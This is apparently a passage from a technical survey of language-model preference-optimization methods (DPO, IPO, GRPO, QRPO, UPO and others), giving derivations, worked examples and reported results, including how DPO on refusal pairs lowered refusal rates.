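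The effect of $\beta$ is easiest to see with a prompt that has only two possible responses, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model. Suppose 73.1% of annotators prefer the first. Since $\sigma(1)=0.731$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the gap in reward at 1. The DPO loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is also 1. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the first response, this means

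$$\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\sigma(1/\beta)$$

With $\beta=1$, the best policy splits its answers 73/27, like the annotators. With $\beta=0.5$ the split is 88/12, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is about 99.995/0.005. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At their default, the policy that minimizes their loss almost always gives the answer that 73% of annotators prefer. RLHF with the same reward and $\beta$ has the same optimum.

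If everyone prefers the first response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap, because no finite gap gives $\sigma(\text{gap})=1$. The best policy then always gives the first response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 100 only slows the approach to this policy.

Unanimity is common because preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024). They point out that a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a small sample. With three labels per pair, that would happen about half the time.

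A learned reward model gives RLHF some protection. Its ideal scores would be infinite too, but developers regularize reward models, and in practice their scores stay moderate. With finite rewards, the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, so it depends on developers stopping training early. The gradient is little help in deciding when to stop, because it shrinks slowly. With $\beta=0.1$ and a unanimous label, a policy that already favors the preferred response with 99.995% probability still has a gradient weight of 0.27 on that pair, more than half the initial value.

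### A finite target: IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the problem to what DPO and RLHF maximize. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both in effect maximize the log-odds of a response being preferred, which go to infinity as the probability of being preferred approaches 1. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The reward of a response is its probability of being preferred to a random response from the source of the training pairs.

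In the two-response example with a unanimous preference, the better response beats the other every time and ties with itself, so its chance of winning against a random opponent is 3/4. The worse response has a chance of 1/4. The gap in reward is 0.5, and the closed-form solution converts it into a gap of $0.5/\beta$ between the log-ratios, which are the implicit rewards divided by $\beta$. IPO trains toward this target with a squared loss:

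$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this one rises again if the gap overshoots. When annotators disagree about a pair, labels in opposite directions pull toward opposite targets, and the best gap lies in between. These are the optimal probabilities of the better response in the example:

| Annotators who prefer it | Method | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
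|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | DPO | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.995% |
| 73.1% | IPO | 55.8% | 61.4% | 91.0% |
| 100% | DPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | IPO | 62.2% | 73.1% | 99.3% |

With IPO, $\beta$ still controls how close the policy stays to the reference in the bottom row. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in small simulations. In one, three possible responses had a consistent order, with one label for each pair. DPO converged on always giving the top response at every value of $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. The simulations involved no language model, so they illustrate the theory but don't show how often the problem harms real training.

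IPO's finite target can leave the trained policy still favoring the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO adds a fixed margin to the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model favored the rejected response by a factor of 1,000, a policy that fits the IPO loss perfectly will still favor it by a factor of nearly 7. The margin is also the same for every pair, however much the choice matters.

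### Doing without a reference model

DPO and IPO both need the reference model's log-probabilities, which means running or storing the results of a second network. Two popular variants remove it. Raheja and Pochhi give the loss of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

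where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward, a change meant to counter the tendency of preference-trained models to write longer and longer answers. The constant $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. It works differently from IPO's target, since the SimPO loss keeps falling after the lead exceeds $\gamma$.

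Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, so a developer can apply it to a model that has not yet had supervised fine-tuning. Its loss is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response plus a term that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$.

Both methods save memory by removing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the loss, but DPO's justification then no longer applies, because the trained policy is not the solution of the KL-penalized objective. Only the learning rate, the length of training and, in ORPO, the supervised term limit how far the policy drifts.

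### When the preferred response becomes less likely

All these losses except ORPO's depend on the gap between two responses, and that gap can widen while both responses become less probable. For example, a reference model might give the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, values that *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses to map the loss. If training lowers these to 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio rises from 4 to 200, and with $\beta=0.1$ the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the policy now gives the preferred response half as often. The combined probability of the two responses has fallen from a half to about a fifth, and the probability they lost has gone to responses that no annotator compared.

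Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. Several groups had already reported it and blamed such things as limited model capacity or the interaction of many training examples. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. They trained models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and on responses of a single token. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

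| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space; several spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

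The top row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". The other rows are alarming because training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" can make it say "Yes".

This happens because of how a language model picks a token. Each token has a vector, and the model favors tokens whose vectors line up with its internal state. A DPO step on one pair moves that state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes most of the negative meaning they share. The remaining difference may point toward "Yes" as much as toward "No".

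For longer responses, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a simple condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the weights would have to move to make each response more likely. If training consists of very small steps on one pair, the preferred response's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

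$$d_w\,\|s_w\|^2-d_l\,\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the strengths with which the loss pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The first term is the direct push. The second is a side effect of suppressing the rejected response, and it is usually harmful, because the two gradients tend to point in similar directions.

In DPO, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are equal. Suppose $\|s_w\|=1$, $\|s_l\|=2$, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The direct push is then 1 and the side effect is 1.6, so the preferred response loses probability. The loss still falls because the rejected response loses probability four times as fast. If the gradients had the same length, the preferred response could not lose probability, however similar their directions. The risk is therefore greatest when the responses are similar and the rejected one has the larger gradient. IPO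 also sets $d_w = d_l$, and its finite target limits the gap without controlling how the gap arises. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that IPO shows displacement too.

Razin and colleagues turned a related analysis into a test for individual training pairs. They sum the model's internal states over each response, then score the pair by taking the inner product of the two sums and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. This score is Chen and colleagues' expression with equal strengths, the sign reversed, and internal states in place of gradients. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred responses' probability fell more for groups with higher scores, and this held for every model. Training on low-scoring pairs made the preferred responses more likely. Differences in wording barely predicted the change in probability, although Pal and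 colleagues had suggested earlier in 2024 that the danger comes from pairs with nearly the same wording. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response.

### How much displacement matters

A model can assign a lower probability to one exact text without getting worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a training step on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response. A policy could therefore give the same answer more often even if it used the annotators' preferred wording less often. DPO has improved many chat models on standard benchmarks, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

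In their safety experiment, however, DPO made models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to each unsafe request, labeled refusals as better, and ran DPO. On the training prompts, the Llama model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the Gemma model's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on new prompts. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts the pair consisted of two refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another moved probability away from refusing, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" had led it to answer "Yes".

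When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length), the refusal rate rose instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the rate fall again. DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of human-labeled responses with clearer contrasts. The method was the same in each case, so the different results came from the choice of pairs.

Filtering has the drawback of discarding 85% or more of the data, and other researchers have changed the loss instead. A common change is to add the supervised loss on the preferred response, weighted by a coefficient $\alpha$. This also prevented the fall in refusals, although it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. Cho and colleagues object that $\alpha$ is hard to set. With common values ($\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$), the supervised term pushes up the preferred response's probability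 at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, so training becomes mostly imitation. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues show that the DPO-Positive loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, without making the preferred response more likely.

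Their own proposal, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x),\qquad 0<\lambda<1$$

The mixture is always at least $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's value, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. If the loss on a pair never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. For a single pair, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1. This policy avoids displacement, but it is the extreme policy that IPO was designed to prevent, so neither method is enough to address both problems.

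Chen and colleagues keep the loss unchanged but rescale the two pushes during training. In the example with a gradient twice as long, the preferred response gains and the rejected one loses whenever $d_w/d_l$ is between 1.6 and 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is outside this range, and their method, reward calibration, moves it toward the range as the gradients change. They report better benchmark results in several settings but not all. It is also unclear when to intervene. In their runs, the desired pattern of gain and loss sometimes appeared only after an early phase, whereas *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the preferred response gained probability slowly at first and then declined.

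*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) studies which replacements for the KL divergence keep DPO both tractable and stable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods. It also points out that filtering out pairs of similar responses can discard useful information, even if a loss based on the gap handles those pairs badly. For example, two medical answers might differ only in the dose of a drug, and a developer would want to keep that comparison.

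## Training on arbitrary scores

$Z(x)$ cancels in DPO only because the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Much feedback rates a single response. For example, a program passes 60 of 100 tests, a formula puts a text at a seventh-grade reading level, or a user clicks thumbs-down. Any of these, expressed as a number, can serve as the reward $r(x,y)$ in the KL-penalized objective, and reinforcement learning can raise that reward by sampling new responses from the policy. Training on such scores offline, as DPO does with pairs, is harder because $Z(x)$ no longer cancels.

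### Policy gradients and PPO

Online methods rely on an identity for the gradient of the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A developer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling responses, scoring them, and making each one more likely in proportion to its score. Only the policy has to be differentiable, so the score can come from a test suite or a person.

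Raw scores make updates noisy. If every response scores between 90 and 100, each step makes the sampled response more likely, even when it is one of the worst. The policy still improves on average, but only because better responses get slightly larger updates. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$, an estimate of the expected score for prompt $x$. The difference $A=r(x,y)-b(x)$ is called the advantage. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

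PPO, which dates from 2017, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward while the policy trains. It also reuses each batch of responses for several small updates. For every token, it computes $\rho$, the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

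where the clip function confines $\rho$ to the given range. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If the advantage is positive, the batch stops pushing the token up once its probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the push down stops at 0.08.

### GRPO

The value model takes up memory, and it has to learn its predictions while the policy keeps changing. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and later used for R1, replaces it with a few extra samples. For each prompt, the algorithm

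1. samples a group of $G$ responses from the current policy,
2. scores each response,
3. subtracts the group's mean score,
4. divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and
5. uses that number as the advantage in PPO's clipped update.

For four responses, the calculation might look like this:

| Score | Minus the mean (0.5) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.29) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
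| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) explains that every token in a response gets the same advantage. When a solution ends in the wrong answer, training therefore makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

When the score is simply right or wrong, the whole update has a compact form. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the update equals

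$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g^{+}-\bar g^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g^{+}$ and $\bar g^{-}$ are the average gradients of the correct and the incorrect responses. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the scores. In a group of eight it is 0.5 when four responses are correct and 0.33 when one is. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division in step 4, which squares the factor to 0.25 and 0.11. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

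If all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong, the factor is zero and the prompt contributes no training signal. With groups of eight, a policy that solves a problem 10% of the time will get every answer wrong in 43% of groups. DAPO, another variant, drops both kinds of group and samples new ones. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group size also wastes samples on easy problems, and studies how to divide samples better among prompts.

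### Two samples make a comparison

With a group of two, GRPO's update depends only on which response scored higher, not on the size of the difference, even if the scores are cardinal. If the scores are $r_1>r_2$, the mean lies halfway between them and the standard deviation is $(r_1-r_2)/2$, so the advantages are always $+1$ and $-1$. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore produce the same update as scores of 0.51 and 0.50. Using the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of the group size $G$, changes the advantages to about ±0.71, but they are still constant.

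This makes two-sample GRPO look like an online form of DPO. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) works out the connection for right-or-wrong rewards. Both methods raise the log-probability of the better response and lower that of the worse one. DPO weights each pair by how wrongly the policy ranks it relative to the reference model, whereas two-sample GRPO weights all pairs with different scores equally, apart from clipping. Wu and colleagues also leave out the KL penalty, so they show only that the updates are similar.

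Larger groups weaken the similarity. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, shows that GRPO can treat the same two responses differently depending on the rest of the group. In a group of two, scores of 1.0 and 0.6 become advantages of $+1$ and $-1$. Adding two responses that each score 0.2 changes the original pair's advantages to $+1.51$ and $+0.30$, so GRPO now raises the probability of the second response instead of lowering it. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update is still a positively weighted average of DPO-style updates on pairs. The two results are compatible because the pairs are the same and only their weights vary.

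Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with the usual groups of sixteen on mathematics problems, using three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the samples and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% overstates how much of the benefit of training was kept, because the untuned models already solved some problems. Groups of two still achieved about 94% of the improvement in average accuracy over the untuned models.

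For the same budget as one group of sixteen samples, the policy can return to a hard problem eight times and draw two samples each time. With a 10% success rate, at least one of the eight pairs contains both a right and a wrong answer 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the single group.

The experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, so they do not show that groups of two are harmless when scores are graded. When two right-or-wrong rewards differ, they always differ by the same amount, so ignoring the size of the difference loses no information. With graded scores, a response's advantage, averaged over many possible partners, is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the share of the policy's responses that score lower (assuming no ties). Two-sample GRPO therefore trains on a response's rank among the policy's own responses and ignores how far apart their scores are.

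### Why single scores are hard to use offline

PPO and GRPO need fresh responses throughout training, and generating text is slow. A developer who already has a file of scored responses would prefer to fit the policy to it directly. In the exact solution to the objective, as in the derivation of DPO, the best policy's implicit reward for a response equals the response's score minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. The developer could therefore train the policy by minimizing the squared difference between these two quantities. But with only one response per prompt, $Z(x)$ does not cancel as it does in DPO.

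The missing term determines whether training should make a response more or less likely. A score of 0.7 is good if the reference model usually gets 0.3 on that prompt, but poor if it usually gets 0.9. $Z(x)$ accounts for this difference. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the score at which a response's probability should stay the same.

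The exponential makes this average hard to estimate by sampling. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, consider rewards that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so the average depends on responses too rare to appear in any practical sample. They calculate that a decent estimate would take roughly $10^{40}$ responses per prompt. The number depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to $\beta$, and if the standard deviation were also 0.1, a few dozen would be enough. However, estimation fails when $\beta$ is small, and developers often want a small $\beta$.

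### REBEL, DRO and KTO

*REBEL* (2024) presents a method that keeps pairs but uses their scores. The loss for two scored responses is

$$\left(\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from DPO. $Z(x)$ cancels as before, but the loss now has a finite target that depends on the size of the difference. With $\beta=0.1$, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 tell the policy to multiply the better response's probability relative to the worse one by about 3,000. For scores of 0.51 and 0.50 the factor is 1.1. Two-sample GRPO would treat these pairs alike.

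REBEL was designed to run in rounds, collecting new responses each time, but the same loss works on a fixed dataset. REBEL needs neither a value model nor clipping. Whitfill and Slocum used REBEL's regression loss for CDPO, with willingness to pay in place of a reward model's scores. REBEL can't use a prompt with only one scored response.

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO) can. It trains a value function $V(x)$ to stand in for $\beta\log Z(x)$ and minimizes

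$$\big(r(x,y)-V(x)-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

over both networks at once. If each prompt has only one response, this loss has a useless solution in which $V(x)$ equals the response's score and the policy never changes. DRO therefore relies on the value function to generalize across similar prompts instead of memorizing individual ones. Matrenok and colleagues also object that training two networks together sacrifices the simplicity that makes offline methods attractive.

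Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{good}}\,\sigma\big(z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)\ \text{ for a good response},\qquad \lambda_{\text{bad}}\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z\big)\ \text{ for a bad one}$$

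Training raises the implicit reward of good responses above the reference point $z$ and lowers that of bad responses below it. The two weights let a developer make up for having many more labels of one kind. KTO estimates $z$ from the policy's current divergence from the reference model and uses the same value for all prompts in a batch, so it does not need $Z(x)$.

The drawback is that KTO is no longer designed to reach the solution of the KL-penalized objective. It also can't distinguish a mediocre answer from a terrible one if both got a thumbs-down. However, its labels can mark two answers as both good, which a comparison can't do, so DPO has to push one of them down relative to the other.

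### QRPO: making the partition function known

Matrenok and colleagues, who work at the Swiss university EPFL, start from the fact that $Z(x)$ depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed. If the distribution were known, there would be nothing to estimate. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), makes it known by changing the reward. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher:

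$$q(x,y)=P_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big)$$

A response that beats 90% of the reference model's responses has a quantile of 0.9, whatever the original scale. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since 10% of responses fall in the bottom tenth, 10% in the next tenth, and so on. The partition function is then a simple integral:

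$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

It is the same for every prompt. The loss is the squared error that was intractable before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\big(q(x,y)-\beta\log Z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big)^2$$

In practice, a developer samples a few responses per prompt from the reference model, scores them once before training, and counts how many of them each training response matches or outscores. Training then needs no further sampling. The training responses can come from people, other models or the reference model.

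With $\beta=0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. Dividing $e^{q/\beta}$ by this number gives the factor by which the best policy changes each response's probability:

| Quantile | Probability under the best policy, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.90 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | 0.07 times as likely |
| 0.00 | 0.0005 times as likely |

Only responses above the 77th percentile gain probability. The largest gain is a factor close to $1/\beta$, and the result resembles sampling 11 responses from the reference model and keeping the best. With $\beta=0.01$, the threshold rises to the 95th percentile.

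These fixed targets help explain when both responses in a pair should become less likely, which a loss based only on their gap does not determine. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$, QRPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. At $\beta=0.01$ or less, it lowered both, as expected when the average preferred response is below the break-even point.

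Matrenok and colleagues got some of their best chat results at $\beta=0.0003$, where only the top quarter of one percent of reference responses should gain probability. Nearly all the training examples are then ones the policy should learn to avoid, and where the freed probability goes depends on how the network generalizes. They saw models improve quickly under these conditions and later degrade sharply. For general use they recommend a larger $\beta$ and several rounds, each using the latest policy as the reference model. For a fixed reward, $N$ rounds at $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/N$. This is not exactly true of QRPO if the quantiles are recomputed in each round, because the reward then changes.

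### What the QRPO experiments show

The coding experiment used LeetCode problems, and the reward for each program was the share of tests it passed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20 solutions to each training problem. DPO and SimPO used only which solution in a pair passed more tests, REBEL used the difference in their rewards, and QRPO used the quantile of each solution's reward.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
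|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% ± 0.5 |
| SimPO | 22.3% ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 26.1% ± 1.8 |
| DPO | 30.2% ± 1.4 |
| QRPO | 32.7% ± 1.0 |

QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, about one and a half times their combined standard deviation. The error bars reflect repeated sampling from one trained model per method, so they exclude variation from retraining. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the lead to information that DPO loses when it converts test results into preferences. But REBEL used the exact differences in test results and did worse than DPO, and QRPO, which discards those differences, did best. If QRPO's lead is real, it probably comes from using each solution's rank among 20 others, or from the pointwise loss.

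For chat, the researchers tuned the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the scores. The researchers trained 225 models per method across different datasets, hyperparameters and sources of responses, and used separate validation prompts to choose the best. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, statistically corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses to 805 prompts.

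| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO has the highest win rate or ties for it in every row. It is far ahead of DPO only in the Llama results on UltraFeedback, where SimPO is close behind QRPO.

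On Magpie-Air, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so the estimated quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference response and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore learned from the outcome of a comparison, although the loss was pointwise. A squared loss fits averages, so some of the noise in these labels can cancel across similar prompts. QRPO's success in this setting is not evidence that finer scores matter, but more reference samples did improve results when the training responses came from the reference model.

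Matrenok and colleagues also examined length bias, the tendency of preference-trained models to favor long answers whether or not they are better. For each trained Llama model, they compared the length of its responses with their implicit reward. Longer responses had higher implicit rewards under DPO and SimPO. Models trained with SimPO wrote shorter answers on average than those trained with DPO, but the correlation was just as strong. It was much weaker under QRPO and REBEL.

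ArmoRM's developers trained it to resist length bias, and the researchers conjecture that this protection is lost when its scores are converted to binary preferences. REBEL fits this explanation well, because it uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but keeps the scores. QRPO fits it less well, because the Llama models in this comparison were trained on Magpie-Air, where QRPO's rewards were also binary. Low length bias does not guarantee short answers. After training on UltraFeedback, the QRPO Llama model won 65.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons before correcting for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its answers were long.

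### What quantiles leave out

Quantiles keep the rank of each response and discard the size of the differences. Suppose three answers to a question about spelling score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and three answers to a medical question score 0, 0.5 and 1 because the worst is dangerous. Both sets get the same quantiles, so QRPO gives both prompts equal weight. This makes $\beta$ easier to choose, because it no longer depends on the scale of the reward. But it also discards how much better one response is than another, which Whitfill and Slocum showed a developer needs to know when a model can't improve on every prompt at once.

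QRPO allows a further transformation of the quantile, such as its square or logarithm, with $Z$ computed by a different integral. This changes how strongly the policy favors the very best responses. Applying the same function to every prompt can't capture differences in importance between prompts.

The derivation also assumes that scores can take many values. If a response can only pass or fail a test, the quantiles are no longer evenly spread. $Z$ is then easier to estimate directly, because it depends only on how often the reference model passes. Matrenok and colleagues derive a version for such rewards but leave testing it to future work. Once the policy has clearly surpassed the reference model, nearly every new response ranks at the top, so quantiles become less informative until the reference model is updated.

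### Goals that preference pairs do not express

Preference data may never capture some of what a developer wants. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024), a study from Pinterest, gives the example of a chatbot for schoolchildren that should write at a suitable reading level. A formula can measure the grade level of any text. The study's reward is 1 for text at or below fourth grade, 0 for text at or above ninth grade, and falls evenly in between, so sixth-grade text scores 0.6. The study combines this reward with a safety score from a classifier that detects threats, insults and similar content.

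Adding rewards is straightforward in principle. If $r_p$ is the reward that explains people's preferences and $R$ is the designer's own, the best policy for their sum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r_p(x,y)/\beta}\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

and each reward contributes its own exponential factor. PPO or GRPO can train on the sum directly. For methods that learn from pairs, the difficulty is that the preferences may point the other way. In the data that Badrinath and colleagues used, the preferred response was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs, and less safe in 22.2%.

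They also argue that preferences are inefficient, because learning a complete ranking of $n$ responses to a prompt takes on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons but only $n$ scores. Ranking eight responses, for example, takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, or eight scores. These counts are correct, but they are a fair measure of efficiency only if a comparison takes as much effort as a score and scores contain no errors. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues made comparisons faster and more accurately than they gave rubric scores. Training also never covers every possible response, so both kinds of feedback depend on the network's ability to generalize.

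A more basic problem is obtaining the scores. Badrinath and colleagues note that any ranking can be written as a reward, for instance by giving the response in place $k$ a reward of $1/k$, but calculating that reward requires already knowing the ranking. The argument works for reading level because a formula can calculate it easily, but no such formula exists for whether an apology sounds sincere. A reward model trained on comparisons can extend people's judgments to new responses, but its scores contain no information about the strength of a preference beyond what the comparisons and the model's assumptions provide.

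### When goals conflict

A DPO-style method called MODPO handles additional goals by adding a margin to the loss. In the formulation that Badrinath and colleagues analyze, the weight on each pair's update becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big]-\big[R(x,y_l)-R(x,y_w)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose annotators preferred a rude answer and the designer's reward puts the polite one 5 points ahead. At the start of training the implicit rewards are zero, so the weight is $\sigma(-5)$, or 0.007, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The pair has almost no influence on the policy, and the little it has still favors the rude answer, because a weight can't be negative.

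This holds for a pair with a single label, which is the usual case. If several people judge the pair and 27% choose the polite answer, those labels have a weight of $\sigma(5)$, or 0.993. They outweigh the other 73%, and the policy moves toward the polite answer, which the combined reward favors. MODPO's weakness is therefore closely related to DPO's trouble with unanimous preferences, which no finite designer reward can outweigh.

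Unified Preference Optimization (UPO) avoids the problem by keeping the two goals in separate terms. It applies a preference loss, KTO by default, and adds a supervised loss in which each response has the weight

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big[R(x,y)-V(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $V(x)$ is a small value function that learns the expected designer reward for a prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. If $\alpha/\beta=2$, a response that scores 0.5 above expectation gets an imitation weight of 2.7, and one that scores 0.5 below gets 0.37. A rejected response can therefore get a large weight if its designer reward is well above $V(x)$. Training is offline and needs no pairs.

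Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO on five Pythia and LLaMA models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the five models. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each answer was better than the preferred response in the dataset. The safety column shows how often the classifier rated the answer as less safe than that response, across six categories and on the riskiest 10% of prompts.

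| Method | Judged better | Less safe | Average reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 8.7 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.1 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.7 |
| DRO | 29.6% | 39.2% | 7.7 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |

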